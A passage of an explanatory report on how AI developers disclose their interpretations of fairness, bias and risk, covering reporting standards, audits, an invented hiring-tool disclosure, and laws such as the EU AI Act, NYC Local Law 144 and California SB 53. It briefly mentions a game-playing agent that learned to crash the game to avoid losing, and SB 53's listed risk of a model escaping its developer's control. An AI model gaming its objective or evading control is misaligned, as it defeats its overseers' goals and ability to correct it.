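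Reuel and colleagues built a public tool that flags such gaps. It shows whether a result is reproducible, how fully its benchmark is documented, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with other results. Readers still have to find out what score would be good enough, and for what purpose.

Companies' own reporting on bias may be getting worse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared successive releases from the same developers and found that their reporting on bias became less frequent and less detailed.

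### Proposals that ask for more

Legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas anticipated part of the problem in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They argued that someone can understand a model's rules completely and still not know whether those rules are justified, and they wanted developers to document the decisions behind a model as well as the model itself. Suppose Alder's tool favors applicants who stayed a long time in their last job. An applicant can understand that rule, but to judge whether it is justified, she also needs to know that Alder built the tool to predict supervisors' ratings, and why.

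A record of decisions is not enough if readers never learn how they turned out. Advocates of value-based transparency therefore want an organization to publish five things:

1. the values that matter for the system, including the people who work with it
2. how the organization understands each value
3. the measurable requirement that stands for it
4. how well the system meets that requirement, and whether it continues to do so
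5. where the values conflicted, and what the organization chose

The list resembles the design publicity that Loi and colleagues proposed, but it also covers the officials who use a model and make the final decisions. An organization that followed the list could still omit who made the choices and what results a rejected measure would have produced.

The most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For full credit, a developer must state which ranges of scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether it set those ranges before running the test. It must also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

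In one example answer, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, because untrained students score 60% on the same test. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that skill, and calls for further tests. Explaining the scores this way removes the ambiguity in reporting that a model "did not cross the threshold".

A developer may withhold details of these tests that could help an attacker and still meet the standard if it shares them with an independent party and includes that party's statement in the report. The rest has to appear in the same document, so readers don't have to search for it. But STREAM covers only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly flawed test.

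Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included stating concretely what evidence would have shown the company's conclusions to be wrong.

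One of their examples shows why a disclosure should include results under an alternative measure. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about problems in virology experiments and disclosed that the model had to pick a single correct answer to each. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's designers later ran both models in a harder format, which they preferred but had not yet published when OpenAI's report came out. In that format, a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report knew which format it had used, but they could not tell from the results that o3 had improved on o1.

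Other proposals concern the people who check a developer's work. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues suggested "audit cards", on which evaluators would record the circumstances of a test, such as their access to data and computing power and whether anyone independent reviewed the results. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues propose that auditors judge a system against public criteria and publish at least part of the outcome. Several of these researchers work for an auditing firm, so they have an interest in the demand for audits as well as direct experience of how audits are done. They report that most auditors publish neither their procedures nor their findings, often because clients insist on confidentiality, and readers who don't know what an auditor tested for learn no more from a pass than from Alder's word "fair".

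All this could produce documents that few people read. In 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and sustainability reports, and it was still inviting comments in September. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind such reports in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope's.) They borrow the accounting principle of materiality, under which a company must disclose information if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions.

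By that test, Alder's criterion is material to an employer who would buy a different tool if Alder had used another criterion. An investor might care only about the risk of a lawsuit, and Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that benchmark scores mean much to investors. Materiality is a good guide to how long a disclosure should be, but Alder has to know who its readers are to apply it, and rejected applicants are not the usual readers of a financial report.

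### Two companies whose interpretations became public

LinkedIn ranks job candidates, posts and possible contacts for its members. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), a paper by the company's researchers, separates two aims that people often combine under the word "fairness". The first is equal treatment, which the researchers want from the AI model. They interpret it as the weaker form of calibration, where a given score corresponds to the same average outcome for every group. The second is equity, a broader set of goals that they assign to product design. For example, a feature that LinkedIn researchers described in 2019 reorders recruiters' search results so that the mix of men and women near the top resembles the mix among all candidates who match the search.

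Because LinkedIn published its reasoning, critics can respond to it. A critic might object that a calibrated score reproduces any bias in the outcome it predicts. If recruiters reply more often to men, a score that correctly predicts replies will rank men higher, just as the healthcare program that correctly predicted costs gave Black patients too little help. LinkedIn could answer that the product's design should correct for this, and the critic could then ask whether it does.

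Upstart's interpretation became public through an outside examination. The company's models help banks decide whom to lend to. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor its lending for discrimination. The firm's task included looking for less discriminatory alternatives, models that serve the lender's purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. According to the firm's final report, published in 2024, the firm and Upstart could not agree whether an alternative predicted well enough for Upstart to adopt.

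In a hypothetical case of such a disagreement, a lender's current model approves Black applicants at 0.84 times the rate of white applicants, and an alternative model does so at 0.90 times. Given one borrower who will repay and one who will not, the current model ranks them correctly 80.0% of the time and the alternative 79.5%. If the margin of error is one percentage point, a monitor can call the two models equally accurate. The lender can reply that its best estimate of the loss in accuracy is still half a point, which would be expensive over thousands of loans. They accept the same data and the same norm but disagree about how close the alternative's accuracy must be to count as "about as well".

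LinkedIn's paper gives the company's reasons for its choice. The Upstart report is more informative in one respect, because it shows where an independent expert rejected the company's interpretation. A company writing its own disclosure can provide something similar by recording objections from its staff, its customers or the people its system affects.

### A sample disclosure

The company, the tool and all the figures in the example disclosure below are invented. Most of the figures come from the earlier examples.

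| Item | Alder's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool treats men and women fairly. |
| Norm | The employer's policy that hiring must not discriminate by sex. |
| Conception | Equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of a recommendation. |
| Measure | The share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends. "Qualified" means that a supervisor gave the person 4 or 5 out of 5 after a trial week, which every applicant worked. |
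| Unit | One job at one employer, with 100 men and 100 women who applied in 2025. |
| Threshold | The tool fails if the rates differ by more than five percentage points. |
| Result | Pass: 72% of 50 qualified men and 75% of 40 qualified women. With so few people, the true difference could lie anywhere between women being 15 points behind and 21 points ahead. |
| Rejected alternatives | (a) Equal selection rates among all applicants, because the men had higher ratings on the whole. (b) Counting a rating of 3 as qualified, because the employer seldom keeps people with that rating. |
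| Results under them | (a) Fail: 40% of men and 34% of women. (b) Fail: 65% of men and 53% of women. |
| Who decided, and when | Alder's head of product and the employer's personnel director, on 2 February 2026, six weeks before the test. Staff representatives preferred (a). |
| Not tested | Race, age, disability and other jobs. |

This disclosure fits on one page, and Alder would already have most of the information. The word "pass" overstates the result, because a test of 90 qualified people is too small to show that the true gap is within five points. If Alder wants to advertise the tool as fair, it should put a short version of the disclosure next to the word "fair": "In a small test, the tool recommended similar shares of qualified men and women, but fewer women overall."

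Alder selected the alternatives itself and could have left out an inconvenient one. A multiverse analysis, which reports results for every reasonable combination of choices, would make such an omission harder. Readers must also take Alder's word for the date, unless the company gave its plan to an auditor before the test.

Even so, a careful reader can work out from this page that supervisors gave a rating of 3 to twice as many women as men, which Alder may not have noticed. When a 3 counts as qualified, the number of qualified men rises from 50 to 60 and the number of qualified women from 40 to 60. The women may have done slightly worse in the trial week, or the supervisors may have marked them down unfairly, in which case Alder's definition of "qualified" builds the supervisors' bias into the test. The staff representatives now have a reason to ask the employer which it was.

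## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

Alder wrote its disclosure voluntarily, but a law might have required parts of it, depending on where Alder sells the tool, who buys it and what its advertisements claim. Laws differ in who decides what a contested word means, who must state that decision, and who may read the statement. In Europe, for example, Alder may one day have to explain its fairness measure in detail to a regulator while telling the public almost nothing about it.

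### The EU's technical file

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and several other purposes count as high-risk. Alder would be the *provider* of such a system, and an employer that used it would be the *deployer*. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias. Providers and standards bodies have to choose a measure, and whoever interprets EU discrimination law, usually a court, makes the final decision.

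A provider records its choices in a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's contents, including the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the system is "designed to optimise for". The provider must also record the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. If regulators enforce this, a provider cannot run several fairness tests and then adopt the one its system passed.

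The deployer receives only instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out their minimum contents, which are much thinner:

| Item in Alder's disclosure | Technical file | Instructions for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Conception of fairness | Only as part of the rationale for key design choices | Not required |
| Measure | Metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts | Metrics for accuracy |
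| Threshold | Through the description of risk management, which covers testing | Not required |
| Results by group | Test reports, and accuracy for specific groups | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Rejected alternatives | Trade-offs in the technical solutions used to comply with the Act | Not required |
| Results under them | Only if they appear in the test logs | Not required |
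| Who decided, and when | Dated and signed test reports | Not required |

The file would cover most of what Alder disclosed, but the Act's wording on trade-offs is open to some argument. Alder chose equal treatment of qualified applicants over equal selection rates. Its lawyers might say this was a choice between two ideas of fairness, and that the Act only requires Alder to record trade-offs between technical solutions. A regulator could reply that the choice of a fairness measure is a key design choice, so Alder must explain it anyway. The regulator has the better argument, but even then Alder need not calculate what the rejected measure would have shown.

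An employer who reads the instructions might learn that the tool recommends 72% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, if Alder considers that information appropriate, but would not learn that Alder had considered selection rates and rejected them. This omission matters more when an employer combines products, such as one vendor's résumé reader that aims for equal selection rates and another's ranking tool that aims for equal error rates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that the combined system may meet no coherent standard of fairness. It recommends that vendors disclose, when they sign a contract, which definition of fairness their tool optimizes for and which other definitions it conflicts with. Article 13 does not clearly require either disclosure.

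### Who may read the file

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, get full access to the provider's documentation and to its training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. They must keep what they obtain confidential.

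Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can see the file if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they must request it from the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay. If the file does not show whether someone broke discrimination law, they can ask the authority to arrange a test of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 77* page. They too must keep the information confidential. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the file stays on its premises, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

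None of these provisions gives employers, job applicants or journalists a right to read the file. They can consult a public EU database, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what it contains. For a hiring tool, the entry will include the tool's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use. An applicant can therefore find out only what the deployer was told. Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system must add a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Amsterdam would have had to publish one for Smart Check, although the city's entry in the Dutch register shows how little a summary may contain.

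Some providers will decide their system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed category, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. That decision is also an interpretation of a legal term, and it determines whether most of the other duties apply. The original Act required these providers to summarize their grounds in the database. The 2026 amendment deleted that requirement, so the entry now gives only the legal condition the provider relies on. The provider must still document its reasoning, but only regulators can ask for it.

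Keeping the file confidential has some advantages. A provider may write more candidly for a regulator than for the public, and an equality body can employ people who understand false positive rates. But it is hard to justify keeping the interpretation itself confidential. Alder would reveal no trade secret by publishing that it compares qualified applicants, and under the argument from legitimacy, applicants as well as officials have a claim to Alder's reasons.

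The question is theoretical for now because most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, welfare and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for the technical file.

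Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. If Alder starts selling its tool in Europe in November 2027 and then doesn't change the design, it may never have to write a technical file. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Whether European standards will choose a measure

European standards bodies could settle much of what the Act leaves open. Once the EU officially recognizes a standard, regulators presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that lawmakers have in effect outsourced difficult questions about values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies can answer the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus among groups with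 opposed interests, which may be impossible. A standard that is too vague gives providers no guidance, while one that is too precise may not suit the many kinds of systems and the different values of the societies that use them.

The relevant draft standard is prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as still in development, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, dates the current draft to November 2026. According to DIN, the draft defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification".

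On that wording, a provider seems to have considerable freedom to specify which kinds of bias count. The standard might then specify how Alder should test for the bias Alder has named, but leave Alder to decide whether unequal selection rates are bias. This would fit a pattern Gornet describes in a doctoral thesis on AI standards, where standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their requirements general. Davis and Schmidt note that earlier technical documents also avoided the dispute over what bias is.

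A standard could reduce what providers have to write down. Under Annex IV, a provider that follows a recognized standard lists it in the technical file, while one that doesn't must describe in detail how it met the requirements. This is harmless if the standard names a measure, because a regulator can look it up, but if the standard lets the provider choose one, the regulator learns very little from the standard's title.

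Members of the public may have to pay to read the draft standard, which DIN sells. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in access to such standards because they form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to a standard that helps determine what counts as discrimination by an AI system.

A provider could follow the standard, pass its own test and still lose a discrimination case, because courts will make the final decision and EU law gives them no fixed number to apply. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds and the fit between fairness measures and the law among the problems investigators face.

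### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City officials chose the measure themselves. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must then publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Alder's customers in the city would therefore have to publish selection rates of 40% and 34% and a ratio of 0.85, even though Alder thinks selection rates are the wrong measure.

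The city decided what to measure under Local Law 144 but set no minimum ratio, leaving readers to judge whether a result is acceptable. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

Some tools give each applicant a score and do not select anyone. The city's first draft of the rules, in 2022, compared groups by their average scores. The final rules of April 2023 compare the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone tested, which they call the scoring rate. An invented example shows the difference. Ten men and ten women take a test. Seven men and three women score 62, and everybody else scores 50:

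| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (first draft) | 58.4 | 53.6 | 0.92 |
| Share above the median of 56 (final rules) | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |

An employer that interviewed the top half would interview seven men and three women, so the second measure is much closer to what happens to applicants. A vendor could also have manipulated the first measure, the ratio of the averages, by adding 100 points to every score. That raises the ratio from 0.92 to 0.97 without changing anyone's rank.

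The newer measure is also flawed, because it doesn't reflect how far above the median people score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, it interviews 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11. The employer could publish the 1.0 without disclosing its interview cutoff.

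The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, so a new user can publish an audit that contains no information about its own applicants. Pooling makes audits cheaper and gives small employers a usable sample, but it can hide large disparities that appear when each position is tested separately, as in the pymetrics study. The rules do not require results for each job.

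A reader can detect some of these problems because the summary must state where the data came from and how many people's sex or race was unknown. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Age and disability are not covered.

### Employers that publish nothing

Employers do not have to tell anyone about their most important interpretation of Local Law 144, which is whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this, roughly, if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

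In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The other employers might have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one they had judged to be outside the law's scope. Outsiders could not tell which, a condition the researchers called null compliance, so it would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. The results show that a duty to publish can produce very little information if each employer privately decides whether the duty applies.

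In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. These violations were only potential because the staff faced the same uncertainty about the law's scope as the students.

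DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law, since an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know that a tool rejected her. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

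The city could fix the gap in the law with little effort by requiring every employer that uses a screening tool to publish either an audit or a sentence explaining why it does not need one, because a false explanation would be easier to challenge than no explanation.

### Neutral models for the US government

The EU and New York City require disclosure in addition to other duties, while under one branch of US procurement law, whether a product complies can depend on disclosure.

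Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04, 2025), guidance to agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), repeats the order's rule that developers may not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model. The rule exempts judgments that the user asked for or that are "readily accessible to the end user".

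Suppose two companies instruct their models to describe rent control as bad policy. One displays the instruction on the page where people use the model, and the other keeps it secret. If the instruction is an ideological judgment, only the company that kept it secret has broken the rule, even though the models give identical answers. The government does not need to decide whether the judgment is correct. The order supports this reading, since it told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

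The exception for disclosed judgments applies only to the ban on encoding them. A separate sentence requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas, and neither that requirement nor the duty to be truthful has such an exception. An agency could therefore argue that the openly opinionated model breaks the neutrality rule. The ban itself covers only intentional encoding, so it does not apply to a slant that a model acquired in training without anyone choosing it.

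OMB distinguishes two levels of disclosure. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more assurance can also request, among other things:

- the system prompts that guide a model when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation"
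- the results of the vendor's bias tests and the method behind them, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- the kinds of output that its filters block
- any changes it made to comply with another government's regulations

The second of these items would cover the political-bias measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. OMB does not prefer one measure to another and sets no passing score, so both could be acceptable even where they lead to opposite conclusions about a model.

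The agency receives these documents, but the exception concerns what the end user can find. An end user may be a civil servant or, if an agency runs a public chatbot, anyone. The memo does not explain what makes a judgment "readily accessible". A sentence deep in a long system card is public, but few users would see it. If the phrase means what Metzen calls publicity, the vendor would have to put the judgment where users can easily find and understand it.

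Agencies are to treat the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, and can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Materiality is also an element of a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly made false claims for payment. These risks could encourage vendors to make honest disclosures or very cautious ones.

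Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause on AI that included the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too.

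The strongest criticism concerns who judges neutrality. The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma. Many people regard opposition to DEI as equally ideological, so using it as the example favors one side of a dispute that a neutral tool is supposed to stay out of. OMB's memo omits the example when it sets out the principle, but the order still contains it. Without an agreed test of neutrality, a vendor may find it safest to guess what the current administration dislikes. The disclosure exception is the best part of the rule because a vendor can meet it without guessing.

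### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers defined the central harm in numbers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

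- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The numbers in the definition exclude ten separate attacks that each kill 40 people, as well as a slow harm to millions of people's mental health. But the statute does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material", so one developer might draw the line at one chance in a thousand and another at one in a million.

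Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI published thresholds voluntarily before the law required it, and they still choose their own thresholds.

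A developer may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The developer sends summaries of risks from models it uses only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot request those summaries.

The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so the company's private interpretation is close to a binding rule. This makes the disclosure more credible, but it also penalizes precision. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to delay any model scoring above 60% on a particular test than a promise to act on "significant" evidence of danger. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

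SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced "our model poses no catastrophic risk" while privately using an unusual definition of "material" might violate this rule or might qualify for the exception. Stating the definition would remove most of the doubt about which applies.

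The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of 50 people. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

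The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. But those who sign it send their full reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where needed to manage the risks. The public can therefore expect to read more about a developer's thresholds in California than in Europe, though officials may read more in Europe.

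### "Bias-free" as an advertising claim

Unlike the laws above, which apply to particular products or buyers, the US ban on deceptive trade practices applies to almost any company that makes a claim about its product. It comes closest to giving the argument from honesty legal force.

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this, and that tests by NIST had found error rates that varied with people's sex and region of birth. It also alleged that IntelliVision claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC's order became final in January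 2025.

Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman the following month, addressed a possible defense in a separate statement: that "bias" has many meanings and IntelliVision's software was unbiased in one of them. He did not accept that every difference in error rates is bias, but he wrote that if IntelliVision had a particular definition in mind, it needed to say so. Because it had left the meaning to its customers, it had to have evidence for every reasonable interpretation they might adopt.

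Under long-standing FTC policy, if an advertisement conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. An employer could reasonably take "our tool is fair" to mean that it recommends men and women at similar rates. If Alder doesn't explain the claim, it would need evidence for that reading, which its own data contradict. If Alder clearly states next to the claim that it compares only qualified applicants, it has to support only that claim. Correcting the impression in an appendix would probably not help, because the FTC considers the overall impression that an advertisement gives.

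Under the order, IntelliVision may still call its software unbiased, but it must do competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or about performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It must also keep records of its test methods, its results and any evidence that contradicts them. Those records are for the FTC, so customers still depend on what IntelliVision chooses to tell them.

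A Texas settlement went further by legally requiring one company to disclose how it interprets the metrics it advertises. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarizes patients' records for hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that whenever it advertises such a metric, it will clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure.

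Both cases ended in settlements, so no court has tested the reasoning on AI bias. Enforcement also depends on officials' priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation, and in December it set aside an order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools. Ferguson's reasoning should be more durable than most because it does not require the FTC to decide what bias is.

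The table gives the position of each regime in December 2026:

| Regime | Who fixes the interpretation | Who must state it | Who may read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, within standards and discrimination law | Provider | Regulators and, on request, equality bodies; the public sees only the instructions for use | Most hiring and welfare duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
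| New York City Local Law 144 | City, for the measure; nobody, for a pass mark | Employer that considers itself covered | Anyone | In force, with weak enforcement so far |
| US Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 | Vendor, subject to the agency's view of neutrality | Vendor | Agency; end users, for encoded ideological judgments | In force; memo expires in December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | State, for catastrophic risk; developer, for capability thresholds | Large developer | Anyone, except for removed details and reports on internal use | In force |
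| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Large developer | Anyone, with similar exceptions | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US deception law | Speaker who states a meaning; otherwise, reasonable readers | Nobody, but an unexplained claim must hold on every reasonable reading | Audience of the claim | In force; settlements only on AI bias |

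## What disclosure achieves and where it fails

Most of these laws rest on the assumption that someone benefits when a company explains its measure. For that to happen, the company has to know which choices it made, the right people have to receive the explanation, and they have to understand it well enough to use it. Philosophers of science call these conditions explicitness, openness and comprehensibility. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check failed on openness, because officials knew their fairness formula and left it out. A page of symbols addressed to job applicants would fail on comprehensibility.

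### What developers know about their own choices

Being explicit about values is harder than it looks. Retrospective value transparency means telling non-experts which values shaped a technical choice, as when Alder explains that it compared qualified applicants because ability should decide who gets hired. Prospective value transparency means telling them which values the choice is likely to promote in use, as when Alder warns employers that they will probably interview fewer women than men if they follow the tool.

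Retrospective accounts work best for decisions that turn a vague goal into a problem a computer can solve. Suppose an employer wants software that finds good employees. The developers might ask managers to label old résumés, which could reproduce the managers' prejudices, or they might use sales figures, which are easy to collect but don't measure teamwork. Whoever made that decision can usually explain it, even if they didn't think of it as a decision about values.

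Disclosure works less well for the risk of error. Developers can report how much worse they considered a false alarm than a miss, since they often set those weights themselves, but they may not know who will suffer from the errors. The developers of the healthcare program that predicted costs could have explained that target candidly without knowing that it disadvantaged Black patients. Separate data on patients' health later revealed the disadvantage.

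A retrospective account misses the solutions a system finds on its own. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear next to a ruler in its training photographs. Nobody had chosen rulers as a sign of cancer, so a record of the developers' decisions would not have mentioned them. A game-playing agent learned to crash the game when it was about to lose. Those failures are obvious, but a system can also learn one reasonable reading of an ambiguous goal without anyone noticing, as when a language model picks up a working meaning of "harmful" from its training.

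A prospective account can cover some of these cases, because a tester can measure results without knowing what produced them. If Alder's tool had learned to favor people who applied from a desktop computer, and fewer women did so, comparing results by sex might reveal the gap. Testing would probably miss the problem if it mainly hurt poor applicants and Alder had no data on income. A prospective disclosure therefore covers only the harms someone thought to measure, which makes the line "Not tested" one of the more useful parts of Alder's page.

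### Whether readers understand a fairness measure

Saha, Schumann and colleagues found in two online surveys that many people find fairness measures difficult even in plain words (*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, 2020). In the first survey, 147 people read a rule that required equal selection rates and answered nine questions about it. One question was whether the rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it does not. The average score was 6.2 out of 9.

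In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules, illustrated with pictures. The rules required equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equal rates of both errors. Participants scored 53% on average when tested on their rule. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so people who guessed would not have done much worse. Yet at least half agreed that they were confident they could apply the rule, and their confidence was unrelated to their scores.

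People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Participants scored 11 points lower on the false negative rule than on the rule requiring equal selection rates. The false negative rule concerns qualified applicants who get no offer, and several participants wrote that they could not see why an employer would turn down someone qualified. Alder's rule is the same rule in different words, since the qualified applicants whom a tool doesn't recommend are its false negatives. Alder's wording may be easier to follow, but the surveys did not test it. The comparison between rules is shaky, because Saha and colleagues dropped questions that gave inconsistent results, leaving four on the false negative rule and seven on selection rates.

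Stating a rule clearly did not always make people use it. In the first survey, 57 of 146 participants admitted to relying at least partly on their own idea of the right decision, and they scored on average more than two points lower than those who used only the rule. They were also worse at explaining the rule, so most of them had probably misunderstood it rather than rejected it. An employer could likewise read that Alder compares qualified applicants and still believe that it selects men and women equally.

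Participants who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 on comprehension, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second survey, where comprehension accounted for only about 1% of the variation in approval (a correlation of about 0.11). Saha and colleagues worry that the people who understand these measures least may be the least likely to protest. If so, a company can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that the public accepts its interpretation.

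The survey results are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because participants had to apply a rule to new cases, while an employer who reads Alder's page only has to notice that the tool passes one test and fails another. But unlike most readers of a model card, the participants received a reward for reading the rule.

### Whether stating values costs trust

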